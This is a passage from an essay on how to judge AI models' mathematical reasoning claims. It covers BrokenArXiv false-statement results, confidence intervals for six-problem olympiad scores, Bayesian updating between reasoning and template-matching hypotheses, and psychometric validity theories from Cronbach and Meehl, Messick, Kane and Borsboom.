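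One failure, offering proofs of false statements, lasted longer. In MathArena's BrokenArXiv test, the team takes a statement from the abstract of a recent mathematics paper, changes it so that it is false and asks a model to prove it. The model passes if its answer states that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on the USAMO, passed only 38% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. GPT-5.5 then reached 72%, so this weakness was also shrinking by spring 2026, at least in OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 did worse on formal proof, proving only 17% of a set of research statements in Lean.

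Early failures were therefore poor evidence of permanent limits. But their disappearance doesn't settle the argument about templates, because a developer who reads about a failure can train on similar material. A sceptic would expect published weaknesses to disappear one by one while unpublished ones remained, whereas a general improvement should remove both. Researchers could test these predictions by recording many failures, publishing a random half and testing new models on both halves a year later. They would have to run the unpublished half on models whose developers could not read the questions, or had at least agreed not to keep them.

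### What five out of six can show

Even before anyone asks about methods, a contest with six problems gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose that a model solves five of six and that each problem is an independent trial with the same success rate p. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p at which the model would solve five or more with a probability of only 2.5%:

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.36.

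The upper end is the value at which it would solve five or fewer with the same probability:

1 − p⁶ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.996.

The result is compatible with a success rate on similar problems anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. A perfect six out of six gives an interval from 54% to 100%, which overlaps heavily with the first.

The usual textbook formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, would give 54% to 113% for five out of six, and an interval of zero width for a perfect score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for small tests, because it relies on an approximation (the central limit theorem) that needs many more questions. It recommends the Wilson interval, which here is 44% to 97%, or a Bayesian one, which is 42% to 96% if all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand. Both are a little narrower than the exact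 interval but still very wide.

An evaluator would need about 54 problems, or nine years of IMO papers, to estimate this success rate to within ten percentage points either way. A developer would have replaced the model long before nine new papers came out. Nine past papers would provide enough problems, but they wouldn't be fresh.

The calculation also assumes that the six problems are a random sample of the problems that matter. But the IMO chooses its problems deliberately, and the 2025 paper had only one hard problem, while Epoch AI counts two in a typical year. A model that solved five of the six in 2025 might therefore solve four, five or six on a typical paper, depending on how well it does on problems with MOHS ratings between 25 and 50, which the 2025 paper lacked. No formula for the interval includes that uncertainty, and more attempts at the same six problems would not reduce it.

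### How far one success should move belief

A success supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it was more likely under that hypothesis than under its rival. Two simplified hypotheses about a model illustrate this. The first is that it reasons beyond familiar methods, so it can sometimes find a step that nothing in its training supplied. The second is that it can apply and combine a wide range of templates but not go beyond them. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of the first hypothesis against the second after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

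Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal odds. A routine problem is one that standard methods can solve, like problem 3 of the 2025 IMO. Suppose the first kind of model would solve it with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.75. These illustrative probabilities don't come from any experiment. If the model solves the problem, the odds become 0.9/0.75, or 1.2 to 1, and the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

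If a problem resists every known method, the first kind of model might solve it with probability 0.4 and the second, by a lucky search, with probability 0.05. Success is then 8 times as likely under the first hypothesis, which raises that hypothesis's probability from 1/2 to 8/9, or about 89%. The model is less likely to solve this problem under either hypothesis, but success on it is much better evidence for the first.

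The starting odds matter too, as the same two successes have different effects on people who begin with different opinions.

| Probability of the first hypothesis at the start | After a routine success | After solving a resistant problem |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 67% |
| 50% | 55% | 89% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |

The result for the resistant problem depends heavily on the assumption that the second kind of model, which has a wide stock of templates, solves it with probability 0.05. If that probability were 0.2, the ratio would be 2 and the final probability would rise only to 67%. Experts can also be wrong about whether a problem resists known methods. This happened to the writer of one FrontierMath question, when a model apparently found a preprint that supplied much of the work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the problem is routine. The first kind of model then solves it with probability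 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the second with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.26. The ratio falls to about 2.1 and the final probability to 68%. A thorough search of the literature can therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the problem.

Unlike successes, failures are more informative on the routine problem. Failing it lowers the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 29%. Failing the resistant problem lowers it only to 39%, since both kinds of model would probably fail.

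### Why repeated successes add less than they seem to

With these figures, ten routine successes would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 86%. This calculation is valid only if the results on different problems are independent under each hypothesis. Problems from the same kind of test seldom meet that condition.

Suppose that a model with many templates has an 80% chance of having been well prepared for olympiads. If it was, it solves each routine problem with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.15. Its overall chance on a single problem is still 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. But a few successes make it almost certain that the model was well prepared, and from then on the two hypotheses predict the same results. Ten successes therefore multiply the odds by only 1/0.8 = 1.25, which raises the probability of the first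 hypothesis from 50% to 56%, and a hundred more would not raise it further.

A different kind of test could add more evidence if preparation for it were independent of preparation for the others. Four such tests would multiply the odds by up to 1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4 and raise the probability of the first hypothesis to at most 71%. That figure is probably too high, because developers prepare models for many popular tests at once. Model size, the likely source of the dominant factor that Kearns examined, is another shared cause of the scores.

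Repeated attempts at one problem are even less independent. The public version of Deep Think failed all ten attempts at the snail problem from the 2024 IMO, and Epoch AI got the same result with a second problem from that contest. If the attempts at each problem are independent, the model's success rate on that problem is probably below about 31%. But there are only two problems from which to estimate the share of similar problems it could ever solve. By the exact method used for five out of six, failing both is compatible with a share as high as 84%.

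### What a claim about ability requires

Better sampling and careful updating do not settle what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben argues that a claim about an ability needs a network of tested relations to other measures, of the kind Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955.

His example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard account of human mental abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, drawing a conclusion from premises or planning several steps ahead. The middle level contains broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory. At the top, a general factor explains why people who score well on one broad ability tend to score well on others.

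Researchers would settle on such a network before writing any test. They would then build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with independently made tests of the same task. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, they would compare many models to check for the expected relations, such as a link with working memory and no link with emotional intelligence.

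An olympiad covers only part of such a network. To support the claim that a model reasons, researchers would need to give the same models fresh tests of the other reasoning tasks and of related abilities. Freiesleben points out that this is easier with models than with people, because one model can take any number of tests.

The comparison across models would have to control for size. Suppose reasoning and emotional-intelligence scores each correlate at 0.8 with model size. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. If the observed correlation were 0.70, the correlation after controlling for size would be (0.70 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.17. Without this correction, the two abilities would seem closely linked when, according to the theory, they should not be.

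Correlations also don't show how good the scores are. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists both USAMO and BrokenArXiv results for seven leading models, which rank in almost the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This would pass a check for related abilities. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 74% on the USAMO, tried to prove 84% of the false statements in BrokenArXiv. To support a claim that a model reasons dependably, the network account would need to specify minimum levels of ability as well as relations between abilities.

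On the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Kane refined, the evidence needed depends on what people want to conclude from a score. Sound marking and enough exam papers would justify the claim that a model can solve new olympiad problems. A claim about unfamiliar problems in law or biology would require results from those subjects, preferably subjects the developer had not prepared the model for. Testing these claims does not yet require a theory of reasoning.

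Freiesleben's disagreement with the inferential account is smaller than it seems, since Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical abilities typically need a network to support them. The inferential account is enough for deciding whether to use a model for a particular job, but claiming that the model can reason also requires the network.

Denny Borsboom's causal account, from 2004, is more demanding. Under this account, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. To meet this standard, researchers would have to find a process that operates inside a model when the model solves an olympiad problem, learns a new game and proves a theorem. They would also have to show that weakening this process lowers the model's scores on all three tasks but does not affect its recall of facts. Freiesleben thinks this is not yet possible,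 because research into the inner workings of models has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition.

Borsboom replies to the network account that correlations are never enough, however large. This matters for the dispute about templates because a model that adapts stored methods and one that derives new ones could have similar correlations on every test that stored methods can solve. Freiesleben answers that a causal structure, if there is one, should produce systematic correlations, so checking them is at least a necessary step. Training experiments go a little further, because researchers can change what a model practises, measure which scores change, and so learn about causes without first identifying the process inside the model.
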